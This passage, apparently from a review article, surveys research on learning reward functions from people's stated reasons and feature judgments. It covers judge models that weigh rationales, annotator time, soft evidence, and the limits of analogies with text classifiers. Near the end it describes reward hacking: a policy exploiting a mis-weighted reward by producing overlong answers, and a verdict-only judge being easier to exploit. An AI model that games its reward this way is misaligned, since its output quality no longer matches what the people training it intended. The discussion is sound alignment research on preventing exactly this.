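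However, the researchers told their model which quality to judge in each category of question. When they asked only about accuracy of information, it scored 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. Giving it a suitable criterion for each category therefore accounted for a third of its advantage on RM-Bench and nearly three-quarters on JudgeBench.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can pick the right answer for poor reasons. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set of advertisements as a human expert, but the reasons it gave were the ads' emoji and clear labels. The expert's reasons were that the other set omitted the product's name and exceeded the length limit.

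In one study, researchers trained language models to judge answers, rewarding only correct verdicts and giving a larger reward when the model's reasons also matched the expert's. One model's average score on two tests was 82.9%, up from 76.8% with training on verdicts alone, and another's rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. Training on verdicts alone also made the models' reasons less like the experts'. Rewarding only the reasons failed too, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

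Other researchers generate the reasons automatically. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) reports that machine-written reasons make preference data more efficient and reduce the bias toward long answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity or conciseness, led annotators to their choices. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies a similar approach to pairs of images and discards the roughly 28% of reasons that fail a consistency check.

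Such reasons take little effort to get, and they may be right when most people would have the same one. Anyone could guess that the person in the kitchen disliked the spill. But a program given only the choice cannot detect when someone had an unusual reason, which is when asking would be most useful. Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models in 2026, and the best listed only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

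### Four lessons for collecting feedback

Work on classifiers suggests comparing methods by the annotator's time rather than the number of questions. Time matters in reward learning too, but the times measured for labeling words do not carry over. A person who explains a choice between two paths has already watched both, so only the explanation takes extra time. It added little for CH-Wang and colleagues' long answers. In the mushroom task, people who had to compare every feature took significantly longer than people who only chose a mushroom, and they were more frustrated. A third group made the same feature comparisons and also described the important features, but did not take significantly longer than the people who only chose. With only 12 people per group, this result could easily be due to chance.

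The conclusion of the driving study could change if the comparison accounted for the time people spend answering. If a comparison takes 10 seconds and a feature question another 5, the 20 combined questions take as long as 30 plain comparisons, and nobody knows whether people would still have preferred the result to one learned from 30 plain comparisons. Of the human tests described here, only the one by Guan and colleagues gave both methods the same time limit.

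The evidence for asking about features early is indirect. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people's answers helped most after only a few choices, and the advantage disappeared as choices accumulated. But all participants answered questions throughout the session, so the study didn't compare people who answered early with people who answered late. The recommendation to ask early therefore rests partly on analogy with classifiers. People may also need to see some options before they know what they want, which is a reason not to ask too early. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a car that drives as they do, but prefer a more cautious one.

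The results most strongly support treating answers as soft evidence. When Basu and colleagues varied the reliability of simulated answers, the program was about as accurate with random answers as with comparisons alone, and its accuracy rose steadily as the answers improved. Wojtowicz and colleagues got their best predictions for moral dilemmas with a much weaker prior than the one they had used during the sessions. Peng and colleagues did well with a stricter rule that treats any feature the person did not mention as irrelevant to the choice, but their participants had the correct reward function in front of them. People explaining their own choices may leave out a feature because it seems too obvious to mention.

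Simulations give some support for letting people decline to answer. Basu and colleagues let a simulated person skip the feature question when all the features contributed about equally. For one true reward, this raised the probability that the program assigned to rewards close to the true one from 0.6 to at least 0.8. The probability fell to 0.23 when the program also tried to predict which questions the person would skip, apparently because it then chose worse questions. Real participants could also skip questions, but the study had no comparison group that had to answer.

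A program also has to distinguish "I don't know" from "this doesn't matter". Under the keep-or-remove method, removing a statement counts as a zero in the person's average. Someone who keeps one statement worth 0.8 and removes three similar ones gets an average of 0.2, even if they removed them only because they were unsure. Raghavan and colleagues also combined the two answers, but an "I don't know" did less harm in their method.

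### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

A list of words covers most of what a simple text classifier can use, but a list of reward features may omit what the person cares about. Suppose a person chose a slow path because it kept away from a sleeping child, but the program offers only speed and spills as possible reasons. The person might pick spills as the closest answer, and the program would become more confident in a wrong explanation. A "something else" option would prevent this, but the program would still lack a feature for distance from the child.

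Some features have no clear name, and some preferences may not divide into features at all. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about the size, color or bounciness of balls in general. They also point out that features can be hard to swap in text. A program can swap the weights of two mushrooms, whereas swapping the toxicity of two answers means rewriting both.

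Relevance can also depend on the situation. A person who doesn't mind a slow soup delivery may want the robot to hurry with a fire extinguisher. A narrow prior on the weight of speed would affect both cases, much as deleting "resume" to fix one email misfiled others. Peng and colleagues more cautiously assumed that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant only to the pair in question. But their reward uses the same feature weights for all pairs, so speed cannot matter in one situation and not in another. Separate weights for each situation would solve this, but each weight would need its own evidence.

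Feature judgments about preferences are also harder to check. Researchers can check the word "puck" against thousands of correctly labeled posts, but no such labels exist for a person's preferences. Peng and colleagues got around this by assigning the preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their predictions on people's other choices, which is closer to real use. Asking people whether the learned description fits them is not enough. For films, participants clearly preferred summaries that took into account which statements they had kept and removed, even though this information had not made the predictions more accurate.

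Disagreement between annotators is ambiguous for the same reason. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement on which exact passages to mark, but they point out that annotators did not have to mark every fault and might have accepted one another's marks. Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. Keeping only the points all annotators agree on, as *RLBFF* does, removes many errors but also preferences that only some people have.

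The most serious difference is that a robot or language model searches for behavior with a high reward, whereas a classifier with a wrong weight for "Tuesday" makes mistakes only on posts that contain the word. Suppose the true reward for an answer is its quality, but an annotator's mistake has led the program to give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.2. If quality and length vary independently and by the same amount among ordinary answers, the learned reward misorders only about 6% of pairs. But training can produce answers far longer than any in the data. If quality can rise at most 2 units above average and length can rise 20, the longest answer of average quality scores 4 points above average, while the best answer of average length scores only 2 points above.

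None of the experiments described here tested this argument by supplying a wrong feature judgment and then optimizing the resulting reward. The driving simulations came closest, because the car optimized rewards learned from noisy answers, and it still drove better than when it learned from comparisons alone. But the errors in those answers were random, and a consistent error would be more dangerous because further answers would reinforce it.

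Accurate reasons may make a reward harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues used their 2026 judges to train another language model. On a creative writing test, the model scored 69.1% when trained with the judge that had learned from reasons and verdicts, and 62.0% when trained with the judge that had learned from verdicts alone. They suggest that the verdict-only judge was easier to exploit because creative prompts often include requirements, such as a word limit, that a superficial judge does not check.
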